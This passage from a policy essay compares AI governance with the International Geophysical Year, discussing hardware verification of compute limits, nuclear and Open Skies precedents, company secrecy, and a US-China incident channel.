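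Engineers may eventually make outside observation less dependent on permission. Casper and colleagues recommend research on devices in computer hardware that would let a company or a state prove it was keeping a promise without revealing its secrets. Such a device might confirm that a developer had stayed below an agreed limit on computing power, which would give outsiders one reliable fact about a hidden activity, much as a satellite's orbit did. But the methods are at an early stage, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that they would have to resist tampering. Because a partner might build in a secret way to fake compliance, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the technology openly and paying people who find flaws.

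### Whether the comparison misleads

Most proposals for cooperation on AI draw on precedents other than the International Geophysical Year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses nuclear inspections and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as models. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses climate science, where governments first needed a shared account of the facts. Bucknall and colleagues cite the basic designs for nuclear weapon locks that the United States gave the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, and the later Open Skies Treaty, which let countries photograph one another's territory from the air with sensors of an agreed quality.

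These precedents are preferable to the IGY for two reasons. Soviet secrecy about Sputnik 2's telemetry may have kept physicists from making a discovery, but it endangered no one, whereas evidence that an AI company withholds may bear on whether its model is safe to use. The IGY also did nothing to limit missiles, and a government that wants to limit AI will need inspection or some other means of enforcement.

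Control of the secrets was also more concentrated in 1957, when two governments held nearly all the important ones and could have released them by changing their own policy. AI companies keep secrets from one another as well as from foreign states, and Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions was that other developers might benefit. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not by itself give researchers access to a company's files. Safety research may also strengthen a rival more directly than satellite geodesy did at the time, because a developer might be able to use a better training method on its next model.

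These objections are convincing for efforts to control AI but weaker for efforts to share research, which is all the IGY's organizers attempted. Nuclear inspectors work under binding agreements, while AI researchers mostly depend, as IGY scientists did, on voluntary rules that let the owner of a secret decide how much to release. The locks and the Open Skies flights were also narrow exchanges whose terms the parties could define in advance. The IGY is more useful for showing what happens to a broad promise of openness when the details remain unsettled. Its participants did best at sharing orbits, where they had agreed on what to send, and worst at sharing telemetry recordings, where they had no such agreement.

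That experience is more relevant to AI because the danger is greater, and a vague rule could now hide something worse than a missed discovery. But the evaluators' agreements have been with American companies, so they cannot show whether a Chinese developer would admit an American evaluator, or an American developer a Chinese one. AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 the two governments took a smaller step, setting up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI. Either government could use the channel to warn the other that a system had gone wrong without explaining how the system worked, much as the IGY's rules came to require a country to announce a satellite but not to describe the rocket's design.
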